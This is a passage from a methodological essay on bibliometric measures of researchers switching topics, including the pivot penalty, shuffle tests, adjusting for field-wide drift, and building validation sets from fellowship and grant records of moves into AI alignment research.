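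The study's example of a switcher, Gary Davis, raises a doubt about the distances. He worked on freeway traffic in the 1980s, moved to the statistics of road safety in the mid-1990s and stayed there. A single lasting move should give a ratio of net displacement to path length near 1, but on the map Davis's path is 67.8 units long and his net displacement is 24, a ratio of 0.35. The study attributes this to his early and late directions partly cancelling along axes at right angles. However, two steps at right angles always give a ratio of at least 0.71. Davis's path must therefore double back somewhere, although the description of his career mentions no such reversal. The extra travel may come from the map, or from having few papers in each block.

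The 15-unit cutoff has no meaning outside this map, because different settings would change the distances between the same papers. The groups may be fairly stable, since few authors had ratios near the 0.6 boundary. Zhang and colleagues also got similar overall results with other settings and numbers of dimensions. For an individual, though, the analyst should calculate every distance from the full embeddings and use the map only as an illustration.

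### Hill and colleagues' pivot measure

The remaining measure takes one new document and asks how far it lies from the author's earlier work. The largest study of this kind is by Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, who call the distance a pivot. They didn't use the text of papers. They counted how often each journal appeared in a paper's references, did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years, and took the cosine distance between the two lists of counts:

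Φ = 1 − (R_new · R_old) / (|R_new| |R_old|)

A paper's pivot is 0 if it cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites only journals the author hadn't cited in those years.

According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields*, the study covered more than 25 million papers in 154 fields, published from 1970 to 2015, and 1.7 million US patents. A paper counted as a hit if it was among the top 5% for citations in its field and year. In a 2024 version of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This decline, the "pivot penalty", appeared in 93% of fields and grew steeper over five decades.

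The penalty might arise because weaker researchers pivot more, so the team also compared papers by the same person. The penalty was smaller in this comparison but still present. A researcher's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than that person's other work, and the largest were 1.8 percentage points less likely.

A natural experiment tested whether pivoting itself lowers citations. When a journal retracts a paper, people who had built on it have a reason to change topic. The team compared researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Those affected by a retraction made larger pivots afterwards, and their work had less impact. This is better evidence that pivoting lowers citations than the raw correlation, but a retraction can also waste months of work, which might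 lower citations even for someone who doesn't change topic.

Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018. Almost all the preprints with the smallest pivots became published papers, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. A study of moves into alignment that used only published papers would therefore miss long moves more often than short ones.

### Criticisms of the pivot penalty

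The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, commissioned one evaluation of the 2024 version. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), the evaluator was concerned that the study included too little about the benefits of pivoting, that rewards might arrive at different times for different kinds of work, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that the measure used journals where it could have used fields.

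The study's supplement contains answers to several of these. The penalty remained when the team used 154 fields instead of 40,225 journals, although only 5% of papers then had a pivot above 0.5. The team preferred journals because they separate subjects more finely and the field labels in such data are known to be unreliable. The penalty was similar whether they counted citations after two, five or ten years. Changes in journal preferences can't explain all of the penalty, because it was only about 28% less steep among papers that one person published in the same journal in the same year.

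The benefits of pivoting are harder to measure with citations. Papers with large pivots more often cited combinations of journals that rarely appear together, but they were especially scarce among the most cited 0.1% of papers. This scarcity is evidence against the idea that large pivots are risky but occasionally bring huge rewards. They may still be good for science, since a neglected problem may need people who will be cited less for working on it. *Nature* responded with an editorial that, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, called for encouraging researchers to explore new fields.

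The typical size of a pivot matters more than the penalty when reconstructing trajectories. In 2020 the median pivot was 0.60 for papers on subjects other than COVID-19 and 0.82 for COVID-19 papers. On this scale, where 1 is a complete change, a threshold of 0.5 would therefore count most papers as topic switches.

Short reference lists explain some large values. Many patents had pivots near 1, partly because their inventors had few earlier patents, or patents that cited little. These values were much rarer among inventors with at least ten patents in the previous three years. Merged profiles can also produce false pivots. The team checked ten authors with a pivot above 0.95 and confirmed that all ten papers were theirs. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If a quarter of such pivots were errors, a check of ten would still find no errors about 6% of the time.

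The three-year window also affects the result. Haddad's first alignment paper is at distance 1 from her ten early documents. If the analyst compares new papers with everything earlier, a sixth alignment paper, after five others and those ten, is still 0.48 away. With a three-year window, the early documents soon drop out of the comparison, and further alignment papers register as short moves. A return to reinforcement learning after four years away would also register as a long move, even though she is going back to what she knows best. Hill and colleagues found the penalty with either choice, but individual trajectories can look quite different.

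### When references have no journal

Hill and colleagues treat a preprint series as a journal, so a reference to a paper that appeared only on arXiv counts as a reference to arXiv. This does little harm in medicine, but in machine learning, where authors cite many preprints, it can almost completely hide a researcher's change of topic.

Suppose someone's old work has ten references to robotics journals and a new paper has ten to philosophy journals, so the pivot is 1. Now add 20 arXiv references to each. The counts become (10, 0, 20) and (0, 10, 20), the cosine similarity is 400/500 = 0.8, and the pivot falls to 0.2. The arXiv papers cited in the old work may be about robotics and those cited in the new paper about philosophy, but the measure counts them all as the same source. Splitting arXiv by subject category would help with this example, but it would help less with a move from reinforcement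 learning to alignment, because arXiv has no category for alignment.

Citation databases rarely list forum posts as references. If an alignment paper cites 12 LessWrong posts, 14 preprints and four conference papers, a database would list only 18 of the 30 references, 14 of them labelled "arXiv". The missing references are the ones most specific to alignment.

The measure works even less well when the new document is a post. Many posts lack the five references that Hill and colleagues require. If the analyst counted links instead and treated LessWrong as a journal, a person's first post that linked mostly to other posts would have a pivot near 1, whatever its subject. Later posts would have small pivots, however much the subject changed. For records that include posts, keeping the formula but replacing the journal counts with embeddings of the text is safer.

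### Reporting frequency and distance separately

Many small moves and one big move can produce the same average distance. For example, one researcher might move 0.2 at each of five steps from one paper to the next, while another moves 1 at the third step and 0 at the other four. Both average 0.2. If the analyst counts any step above 0.5 as a switch, the first researcher has no switches and the second has one, which is the difference that matters when looking for entry into a new field.

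This is why Yang and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in 2023, score each scientist on both how often and how far they move. To calculate the distance score, which they call exploration distance, they list the topics of a new paper and of the five before it, measure the distance between every pair of topics, and average the results. Two topics are close if they tend to occur with the same other topics.

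They suggest that relying on a single number is one reason earlier studies disagree about whether switching helps a career. Hill and colleagues measured distance, Zeng and colleagues measured frequency, and both found that switching was a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues used a different measure of distance and found a benefit. Other differences between scientists also matter. In Yang and colleagues' data, frequent switching seemed to go with fewer later citations, but the link disappeared once they controlled for past success, because scientists who had done well tended to switch less.

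Because exploration distance averages over all pairs of topics, it mixes breadth with movement. If someone writes every paper about the same two topics, 0.6 apart, the four pairs between any two papers have distances of 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The exploration distance is then 0.3, even though the person has never moved. A scientist with a low exploration distance may move only short distances, or may just write papers with closely related topics.

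In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* also has separate measures of how specialised a researcher is in each period and how similar their topics are to those of the period before. When a researcher became one standard deviation more specialised, their citations per paper rose by about 26%.

A clear way to report how often and how far researchers move into alignment is to give the share of steps above a stated threshold and the median length of only those steps. A researcher with one long step and 19 short ones then has a frequency of 5% and a distance equal to the length of the long step.

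### How far an unchanged researcher seems to move

Two small samples of a researcher's papers will differ by chance even if the researcher's interests haven't changed. Suppose each paper is equally likely to be about reinforcement learning or alignment, independently of the others. With four papers in each of two periods, the share about alignment will differ between the periods by 27 percentage points on average. With 40 papers in each, the average difference will be 9 points. Gautheron notes that, for the same reason, his change score will never be exactly zero.

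For the straight-line distance between two averages, a formula gives the size of the effect:

expected D² = true D² + s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of documents in the two periods, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances within each period. Each variance is the sum of the documents' squared distances from their average, divided by n − 1. Haddad's variances are 0.36 and 0.69, so with ten documents in each period the extra terms come to about 0.10. Subtracting that from her squared displacement of 0.62 leaves 0.52, so her corrected displacement is 0.72 instead of 0.79.

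Noise affects total path more than net displacement, because each step adds noise that doesn't cancel. The median switcher in the transportation study had 21 papers spread over four blocks, or about five per block. The study also weighted papers by citations, so a single highly cited paper could determine a block's position. Its author, Seongjin Choi, reports that he had two papers by 2019, both on connected vehicles, and that a future collaborator ranked 4,147th among his nearest neighbours, based on his average position.

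**A shuffle test** estimates how large a distance chance alone would produce, and it works with any of the formulas that compare two periods:

1. Put all of the researcher's documents from both periods in one pile.
2. Deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the distance between the groups.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

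There are 184,756 ways to divide Haddad's twenty documents into two groups of ten, few enough to check them all. The cosine distance between the groups averages 0.14 and reaches her 0.57 in only 1.1% of divisions, so her move is unlikely to be chance. If she had written only five early documents, four on reinforcement learning and one on robotics, her topic shares and distance would be the same, but 7.6% of divisions would reach that distance. Reports should always give the distance with its baseline, because the same 0.57 may be much stronger evidence of a move for one person than for another.

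The test assumes that documents are independent, but papers often come in runs from one project. On Zhang and colleagues' map, 24% of successive papers fell in the same small square as the one before, compared with 18% when they shuffled the order. The test could therefore wrongly show a change of direction for someone who alternates between two long-standing interests, a few papers at a time. Shuffling whole projects instead of single papers reduces this problem. If the record includes posts, the analyst should also shuffle posts and papers separately and keep each period's actual proportion of the two. Otherwise a switch from papers to posts could be mistaken for a change of topic.

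In a large panel, a 1% cutoff will still flag some researchers who never changed topic. Among 1,000 such people, it will flag about ten. If only 20 people in the panel really moved, a third of those flagged could be false positives.

### Weighting by co-authors

The calculations above count each document fully for each of its authors, as Hill and colleagues do when they collect a researcher's earlier work. But they then average the authors' pivots to get a single pivot for the paper. If a newcomer with a pivot of 0.9 joins four established alignment researchers with pivots of 0.1, the paper's pivot is 0.26, and the newcomer's move is no longer visible, so a study of individuals should keep each author's own value.

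Another option is to give a paper with n authors a weight of 1/n, as Gautheron does when estimating what each physicist knows. He reasons that each author is less likely to have contributed any particular idea when a paper has more authors. Suppose Haddad's five alignment papers have ten authors each and all her other papers have two. Weighting changes her later shares from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.33, 0.50, 0.17) and lowers her cosine distance from 0.57 to 0.29, only because her alignment papers had larger teams.

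Dividing each document's weight by its number of authors can exaggerate a researcher's move. A forum post with one author would count ten times as much as a paper with ten authors, even if the post took an afternoon and the paper a year. These weights are therefore better used only among documents of the same type.

Gautheron also repeated his analysis using only papers on which the physicist was first or last author. Physicists with more varied expertise still changed more, but the link between having many collaborators and changing less was weaker. The check is imperfect because high-energy physicists often list authors alphabetically. He excluded purely experimental papers from the whole study because a list of thousands of authors doesn't show what any one of them specialises in.

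Donner and Blümel found no gain from weights in earlier tests, so full counting is a reasonable default. A weighted version is still worth calculating, because readers should know if someone's move disappears under it. That would mean their alignment work consists mostly of papers with many authors.

### Subtracting the drift of a whole field

A researcher may also change topic because their colleagues do. Among the physicists in Gautheron's study, attention to dark matter doubled between the two periods, largely at the expense of neutrinos and electroweak physics. A neutrino physicist who took up some dark matter work in those years was making the same shift as the group overall.

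To separate personal change from shared change, the analyst subtracts the average change of a comparison group:

excess change = (q − p) − (q_group − p_group)

Suppose researchers who started with the same mix as Haddad moved on average from (0.8, 0.2, 0) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Her change is (−0.6, +0.1, +0.5) and the group's average change is (−0.1, 0, +0.1), which leaves an excess of (−0.5, +0.1, +0.4). Measured by total variation, her full change is 0.6, and the excess over the group is 0.5.

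The comparison group should be people who started on similar topics. If reinforcement learning and alignment grew together, every reinforcement learning researcher might seem to have moved towards alignment when compared with all of computer science. The group should also include people who later left the field. Gautheron's group has only physicists with at least five papers in both periods, so it excludes those who moved furthest, and its average change is probably too small.

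Gautheron defines entry relative to the group's average, which can itself drift. A physicist enters an area when the share of their work in it goes from below that average to above it. This rule can record a move by someone whose own share hasn't changed. If a researcher spends 10% of their time on alignment throughout while the average rises from 5% to 15%, the rule records an exit. Someone who goes from nothing to 12% over the same years never gets above the average, so the rule doesn't record an entry.

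Whether to subtract drift depends on the question. A funder who wants to know whether a grant drew people into alignment needs the excess change, because some of them would have moved anyway. Someone counting how many people now work on alignment needs the raw change, because people who moved with the drift still work in the field.

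## Testing the measures on researchers known to have moved

A shuffle test can show that a measured move is larger than chance would produce, but not that the researcher changed topic. If a database has merged Dana Kim's papers with those of a protein researcher who began publishing in 2020, the merged profile will easily pass the test. To check whether a measure detects real moves, an analyst needs researchers whose change of topic is known from a source other than the text being measured, such as a grant, a job or their own account.

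Most studies of topic change have no such source. Lu and colleagues defined moves into AI by the labels on authors' papers, so nobody can use those moves to check the labels. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorts 20,690 authors into safety, ethics or a mixture by keywords in their papers. A keyword-based measure would match that sorting even where the sorting was wrong.

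Jurgens came closer by identifying newcomers to natural language processing in two ways, once from publication records and once from people who had declared a PhD. But both groups included only people with at least three first-author papers on the subject, so they left out anyone whose papers the topic labels had missed.

### Physicists and chemists who moved into biology

The Human Frontier Science Program, an international funder of life science research, offers Cross-Disciplinary Fellowships to people with a doctorate in another field, such as physics or chemistry. Its application guidelines restrict them to applicants without experience in the life sciences. Fellowship records therefore identify people who made a large change of topic, and roughly when, without relying on their papers.

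Donner and Blümel tested measures of breadth on these fellows in the January 2026 revision of their study. They searched Scopus by hand for fellows from 2005 to 2016 and found 94. For 86 of them, they found a control, a randomly chosen researcher with the same main research area, a publication count within 10% of the fellow's, and first and last publication years within one year of the fellow's. All the controls had at least ten publications and had worked in Germany at some point.

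The simplest measure averages the SPECTER similarity of every pair of a researcher's papers. The mean was 0.63 for fellows and 0.67 for controls, with a standard deviation of 0.06 in each group. The fellow had the lower average, as expected, in 72% of the matched pairs.

Donner and Blümel also tried a furthest-neighbour measure. For each paper, they took its similarity to the author's least similar other paper, then averaged these values over all the author's papers. This should pick up distant topics because it leaves out the many similar pairs within a topic. Suppose someone has nine physics papers and one biology paper, with a similarity of 0.9 within physics and 0.5 between the subjects. The average over all pairs is 0.82, not far below the 0.9 of someone with only physics papers. The furthest-neighbour score is 0.5, because the biology paper is the furthest neighbour of every physics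 paper.

The nearest-neighbour measure instead records how similar each paper is to the researcher's other paper most like it. In this example it gives 0.86. Donner and Blümel included it as a contrast and expected it to do badly, because it would make someone with several papers on each of two distant topics look like a specialist.

| Measure | Cohen's d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
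| Average similarity of all pairs | −0.81 | −1.12 to −0.50 |
| Furthest neighbour | −0.87 | −1.19 to −0.56 |
| Furthest neighbour, weighted by contribution | −0.85 | −1.16 to −0.53 |
| Nearest neighbour | −0.54 | −0.85 to −0.24 |
| Average shortest path between papers | 0.82 | 0.50 to 1.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. The last value is positive only because that measure uses distance instead of similarity. It is based on the shortest route between two papers, which may pass through other papers. The direct route is nearly always the shortest, so the result is almost the same as for the simple average. The furthest-neighbour measure did slightly better than the average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

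The weighted version was meant to reduce the influence of a stray paper to which the researcher had contributed little, but it can't do much to reduce it, because it applies the weights only after choosing each paper's furthest neighbour. In the example above, every paper scores 0.5, so the weighted average is 0.5 whatever the weights. A single paper by a namesake would have the same effect as the biology paper, so the measure is risky on unchecked profiles.

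### What an effect size of 0.85 means for one person

Statisticians usually call a d of 0.8 large, but d measures the difference between group averages, and individuals can still be hard to tell apart. If scores in both groups are bell-shaped with the same spread, a d of 0.85 means the two curves overlap by 67%. A randomly chosen fellow has a 73% chance of looking broader than a randomly chosen control. With a cutoff halfway between the two means, an analyst would classify 66% of people correctly, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

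A flagged researcher is less likely to have moved when movers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 researchers have moved, and the scores separate movers from non-movers as well as they did for the fellows. The halfway cutoff flags 33 movers and 319 non-movers, so only about one in eleven flagged researchers has moved. A stricter cutoff that flags 5% of non-movers finds 11 of the 50 movers and also flags 48 non-movers.

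These figures are not quite error rates for the measure, because Donner and Blümel chose the controls without knowing their breadth. Some controls had probably worked on very different topics too, and a perfect measure would also have given them low similarity. But physics and biology are far apart, and someone who moves from reinforcement learning to alignment would probably be harder to tell from their colleagues.

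The study also tested breadth rather than movement, since all five measures ignore the order of the papers. The fellowships have dates, but Donner and Blümel did not test whether one could infer those dates from the papers.

### The self-citation check

As a second check, Donner and Blümel used self-citations. Specialists can cite their own earlier papers more often, because those papers are more often relevant. Among 179,298 researchers who had worked in Germany, they compared the weighted furthest-neighbour score, which is higher for specialists, with three indicators:

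- Self-citations as a share of all references had a correlation of −0.04, slightly in the wrong direction.
- Self-citations as a share of the author's earlier papers that could have been cited had a correlation of 0.40.
- The connectedness of the author's papers through self-citation also had a correlation of 0.40.

They had expected moderate correlations, because how often researchers cite themselves also varies with personality. They suspected that the first result reflected how many papers an author had written.

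The same problem may affect the two encouraging results. An author with more papers has more chances of a very distant furthest neighbour, more earlier papers left uncited, and more papers unconnected to the rest. Prolific authors would then look broad on both sides of the comparison. The check also isn't independent of the embeddings, because SPECTER was trained on citations. The fellowship test is better evidence on both counts, because the pairs had similar numbers of papers and the funder's decision didn't depend on SPECTER.

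Donner and Blümel list several limits of their study. The fellows were all junior researchers entering biology from other sciences. The study included no senior researchers, nobody from the social sciences or humanities, and no group known to be specialised or moderately broad. They used one embedding model and a few variants of the measure, and did not test measures proposed by other groups. They say that none of those had been validated on independent data either.

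### Agreement is not validity

Researchers sometimes offer agreement between several measures as a different kind of evidence. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. They counted an application as a pivot if the programme was in a different subject from the applicant's most recent degree, and 38.5% of applications met this definition. They could identify the change of subject from admission records, so they didn't need publications.

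They measured the size of each pivot in three ways. The simplest was a yes-or-no indicator. The second used published distances between subjects, which compare how often 20,000 common words occur in each subject's abstracts. The third treated two subjects as close if applicants moved between them more often than chance would predict.

For example, suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants have physics degrees and 200 of the 10,000 apply to astronomy. By chance, 10 physicists would apply to astronomy. If 100 do, the calculation is

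ln(100/10) / −ln(100/10,000) = 0.5

and the distance is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. A distance of 0.5 would mean that the move was exactly as common as chance.

Because the scales differ, Xiang and colleagues calculated the effect of an average pivot on each, after allowing for grades, test scores and other characteristics.

| Measure | Fall in chance of admission | Fall in rate of graduating |
|---|---|---|
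| Different subject, yes or no | 1.09 percentage points | 11.6% |
| Applicants' behaviour | 0.87 percentage points | 10.4% |
| Vocabulary of the subjects | 0.80 percentage points | 10.7% |

The university admitted 15.0% of applicants, so the smallest of these penalties is about a twentieth of an applicant's usual chance. The penalty evidently doesn't depend much on how one measures a pivot, though the measures agreed less in smaller analyses. When Xiang and colleagues compared several applications by the same person in the same year, they found a significant penalty with the yes-or-no and behavioural measures but not with the vocabulary measure.

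But all three measures start from the same list of subjects, so a wrong entry would affect every measure. A language model assigned 791 kinds of earlier degree and 119 doctoral fields to 254 subject categories, and one of the researchers checked the assignments by hand. Even a correct assignment can be debatable. A physics graduate who applies to study astronomy counts as a pivoter on the yes-or-no measure, and the vocabulary distance between the two subjects is 0.32, slightly above the average of 0.305 for pivots. Many astronomers would call that the normal route into their field. The three measures could therefore all show a penalty and still misidentify who had changed discipline.

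Agreement between measures is even weaker evidence of validity when the measures are variants of one idea. *Bridging Through Absence* (2026), a study of researchers who return after a break, reports a correlation of about 0.75 between two measures of how much someone cites across research communities, and treats this as evidence of validity. Both measures use the same citations and the same division into communities, so they would probably correlate even if the communities were badly drawn.

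Disagreement between measures is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one measure misses something the other captures. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026) compares the 50 most-published authors on general relativity with their field as it changed during the twentieth century. Two of its four measures use the same reference lists, one through the language of the cited works and the other through which authors are cited together, yet they often place the same researcher differently. Deciding which measure is better requires asking the researchers or consulting another outside record. LMU Munich's *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (2026) describes one such check, which compares citation-based indices of disruptive research with researchers' own assessments.

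### Who could be in a test set for alignment

Nobody seems to have published a test set of researchers who moved into alignment, with matched non-movers. The closest is the dataset in the LessWrong post *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which covers 647 participants and alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships. It comes from LinkedIn profiles and includes perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. About 80% appeared still to be working in AI safety, but this figure relied on AI tools and subjective judgement. The data are available on request. The post describes no comparison group and no link to the fellows' papers.

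Most of the data needed for a proper test set is public. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, from the fellowship programme ERA, lists names, home disciplines and projects. One fellow, a doctoral student in applied physics who studied collective behaviour in ants, cells and centipedes, did a project on safety frameworks for AI companies. The PIBBSS fellowship is especially suitable. Its fellows typically have a PhD or are working towards one, according to *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, and come from other fields that study complex or intelligent behaviour, so they are more likely to have earlier papers to compare.

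Grants can be even clearer evidence of a move. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research, to help the recipient move from theoretical computer science. But grant lists can be incomplete. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants from the same fund, and 52 of the recipients had asked not to appear in public reports.

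A fellowship or grant alone doesn't prove a lasting move. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, and one described the job as being on Anthropic's pretraining team. The test set should therefore require a second source, such as a later job in alignment or a statement by the researcher. MATS publishes statements from alumni, including one who says the programme gave them the confidence to continue switching to a full-time career in AI safety. Surveys could add more, but MATS warns that its 123-respondent survey from 2025 is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

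Recent fellows also need time to publish. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 31 of the 33 fellows in one earlier cohort had at least one publication, compared with 12 of 87 in a later cohort that had finished about six months before. A test that included the later cohort would count many fellows as missed moves only because they had not published yet. A reasonable minimum is five documents before the move and five after it, counting forum posts.

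### Choosing the non-movers

Each mover needs at least one match who worked on the same subject before the move, started publishing at about the same time and has a similar number of papers and posts. Donner and Blümel matched on each researcher's main research area across their whole record. That could pair someone who moved into alignment ten years ago with someone who has always worked on it.

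The non-movers also need outside evidence that they stayed, such as a CV or a short questionnaire. Some of them should be people whom a poor measure would mistake for movers:

- reinforcement learning researchers who joined an AI company but kept their topic
- people who moved into another new subject, such as climate modelling
- people who began posting on forums about their old subject

Without these groups, a measure that only detected new employers or a chatty style could do well.

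Rejected fellowship applicants had the same interest in alignment as those accepted, but many may have entered the field anyway, so the analyst can't treat them as a comparison group that stayed out. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, according to MATS (2026), for roughly 120 places. Rejected applicants would be more useful for studying whether a fellowship causes people to move.

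### Coding without seeing the answer

Two people should independently decide who moved and when, using the outside records with all lists of publications removed. Otherwise, in a doubtful case, they may notice an alignment paper from 2022 and settle on that year. A separate analyst then runs the measures without seeing their decisions.

The date of a move should be a range. A researcher might begin reading about alignment in 2019, post about it in 2020 and take a job in it in 2022. If her biography says she began working on alignment between 2020 and 2022, the coders could record that range, and the analyst could count any estimate within a year of it as correct.

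The test also requires checking that the papers belong to the right people. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) has a workable method. It matches 95 AI researchers to OpenAlex identifiers, confirms each match with at least one known paper, and removes wrong papers by comparing author lists, abstracts and the original pages. Xiang and colleagues used a looser method for their much larger sample. If OpenAlex had only one author with a student's name, they assumed that author was the student, and if it had none, they assumed the student had never published.

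The analyst can then run each measure once on the hand-checked records and once on the database's own profiles. The difference shows how many moves identity errors hide or falsely create.

### Error rates for detection and date

The analyst should choose the threshold on half of the test set and report results for the other half, because a threshold will look more accurate than it is if it is tested on the people used to choose it. Suppose the second half has 100 movers and 200 non-movers, and the measure flags 80 of the movers and 20 of the non-movers, for a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. With samples of this size, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%, and the true false alarm rate from about 7% to 15%.

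In a panel of 2,000 researchers of whom 100 had moved, the same measure would flag 80 of them and 190 who had not moved. A reviewer would need to check all 270 and would still miss the 20 movers it did not flag.

The analyst should measure errors in dating moves separately from errors in detecting them. Suppose that, of the 80 movers detected, the measure dates 8 a year too early, 30 in the right year, 30 a year too late and 12 two years too late. It is then accurate to within a year for 85% of the movers it detects, but for only 68% of all 100 movers. On average, it dates moves about 0.6 years late, which the analyst can allow for when comparing their timing with an event such as a new grant programme. The analyst should also report the results separately for papers alone and for papers with posts, since adding posts might remove most of the delay.

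Even a careful test set of this kind would probably make the measures look more accurate than they are. Fellowships, grants and new jobs mark abrupt moves, and the people who make them are easy to find. Bauer, who added two alignment papers a year to the usual four on reinforcement learning, might never appear on a list of fellows, grant recipients or new hires. To include people like that, the analyst could ask a random sample of authors what they have worked on and when. Donner and Blümel suggest self-ratings for much the same reason, to cover levels of breadth not found among the fellowship holders in their study.

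## Building yearly records when some work is missing

Analysts measure topic change across many people by building an author-year panel, with one row per researcher per year. They have to decide which researchers to include, how long each period lasts, how large a change counts as a move, and how to treat years with no documents. These choices can shift the recorded date of a person's entry into alignment research by years, and missing posts can shift it further.

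An invented researcher, Ruth Adeyemi, moved from reinforcement learning to alignment between 2020 and 2025.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning papers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment posts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Alignment papers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

None of the posts announces or repeats a paper, so she has 28 separate works. A database that holds all nine papers and none of the 19 posts has a coverage gap of 68%. But the gap is zero in 2020 and 100% in 2023, so the database misses most of her work in the years when she was changing topic.

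### Three panels from 2026

Three studies from 2026 made very different choices. Jurgens compared changes of venue with changes of topic in natural language processing, starting with 320,775 authors. Of these, 50,552 had published in one of the chosen conferences or journals in 2015–2020. Jurgens kept the 5,403 who had written at least three papers on natural language processing in those years, if those papers made up at least half of their output. Of that group, 4,181 had at least one more paper on the subject in 2021–2026 and stayed in the sample.

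The last step, which Jurgens describes as removing people who had left research, also removes anyone who kept publishing but stopped writing about natural language processing. This does little harm in a study of where people publish their work on one subject, but in a study of topic change it would remove the people who changed topic most completely. If the two periods were 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, for example, it would remove Adeyemi, who wrote nothing on reinforcement learning after 2022.

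*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers the 3,000 most prolific authors in each of five subfields of AI. The researchers divided each author's papers into five-year periods, calculated the share on each topic, and compared adjacent periods by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The median author's divergence was between 0.25 and 0.30 in each subfield, which they interpret as fairly stable interests. Most of the 15 most common moves between topics led into AI. For example, 241 more moves went from computer vision to AI than from AI to computer vision.

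The third study, Lu and colleagues' panel of computer scientists, uses yearly majority labels. It includes only authors with at least two computer science papers, which reduced the number of people from 5.3 million to 3.7 million.

| | Jurgens | Li and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | people established in one field who still publish in it | the most prolific authors | anyone with two papers |
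| Length of period | six years | five years | one year |
| What changes | share of papers at each kind of venue | share of papers on each topic | most common subfield |
| What counts as a move | a fall of 10 points or more in the share at language conferences and journals | no cut-off | a new label |
| Silent periods | ruled out by the entry conditions | nothing to compare | skipped |
| Newcomers | studied separately | no score until their second period | counted in inflow but not in moves |
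| Main result | general machine learning venues gained 8.6 points | median divergence of 0.25–0.30 | 54% of moves led into AI |

The results in the last row can't be ranked against one another, because they describe different people and different kinds of change.

### Who qualifies, and for how long

Li and colleagues chose authors by output, which tends to bring in merged profiles because a profile that combines several people has more papers. They mention a "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications. They argue that such cases hardly matter because only 0.31% of their 111,329 authors, or about 345, have an h-index above 100 (more than 100 papers with more than 100 citations each). Some of these must be real people with long careers, but if all 345 profiles were among the 15,000 or fewer authors chosen for high output, they would make up more than 2% of that group.

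The list of papers used to choose the authors is also incomplete. Li and colleagues collected papers by DOI and found 23,135 from the three main machine learning conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted accepted papers from the same three conferences' own proceedings and found 24,532 between 2020 and mid-2024 alone. Missing DOIs probably explain much of the difference, and they could change which machine learning authors seem prolific enough to study.

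The length of the period matters as much as the choice of people. Suppose an author writes one paper a year and alternates between two topics. With yearly periods, the divergence is 1 bit every year, which is the maximum. With five-year periods, the author has three papers on one topic and two on the other, then the reverse, and the divergence is only 0.03 bits. Longer periods keep alternation from looking like constant movement, but they can also hide a real move followed by a return.

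Jurgens's robustness checks show how much this can matter in real data. Comparing the six years before the end of 2020 with the six years after it gave the 8.6-point gain for general machine learning venues. Comparing three years on each side gave 3.6 points, partly because the shorter window stopped in 2023, before much of the shift. Jurgens also tried dividing years from 2017 to 2022, reselecting the authors each time. The gain was always positive but ranged from 1.6 to 9.0 points, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

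### What counts as a move

Jurgens called authors migrators if their share of papers at language conferences and journals fell by at least 10 points, and stayers if it changed by no more than 5 points either way. Leaving out the people in between makes the contrast clearer, but the two groups no longer add up to the whole panel. An analyst who wants the percentage of people who moved has to classify everyone in the panel.

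The choice of topic list can determine whether the migrators seem to have changed topic. With OpenAlex's subfields, migrators and stayers both had a median cosine similarity of about 0.95 between their earlier and later work, but about 74% of the papers were in a single subfield, "Artificial Intelligence". When Jurgens used 50 clusters of similar papers instead, the migrators had clearly changed topic more than the stayers.

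A majority label can also show a move when a researcher's interests haven't changed. If someone alternates between an AI paper one year and a systems paper the next, Lu and colleagues' rule records a move every year. Some of the 918,862 moves they recorded probably come from people with two steady interests and few papers.

The result for age is also odd. Lu and colleagues found that researchers are most likely to move into AI at an academic age of about 32, and describe those who move as mid-career. But they define academic age as years since first publication, and 32 years after a first paper is late in most careers. Merged profiles might contribute, because a profile that combines two people has the earlier of their two starting dates and usually more label changes than either person would alone. The team's hand check found few merged profiles, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

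### One researcher, several dates

For Adeyemi, the choice of weight for posts matters most. The table shows alignment as a share of each year's work when a post counts as zero, a quarter of a paper, or a full paper.

| Weight of a post | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | no papers | 100% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 0% | 11% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
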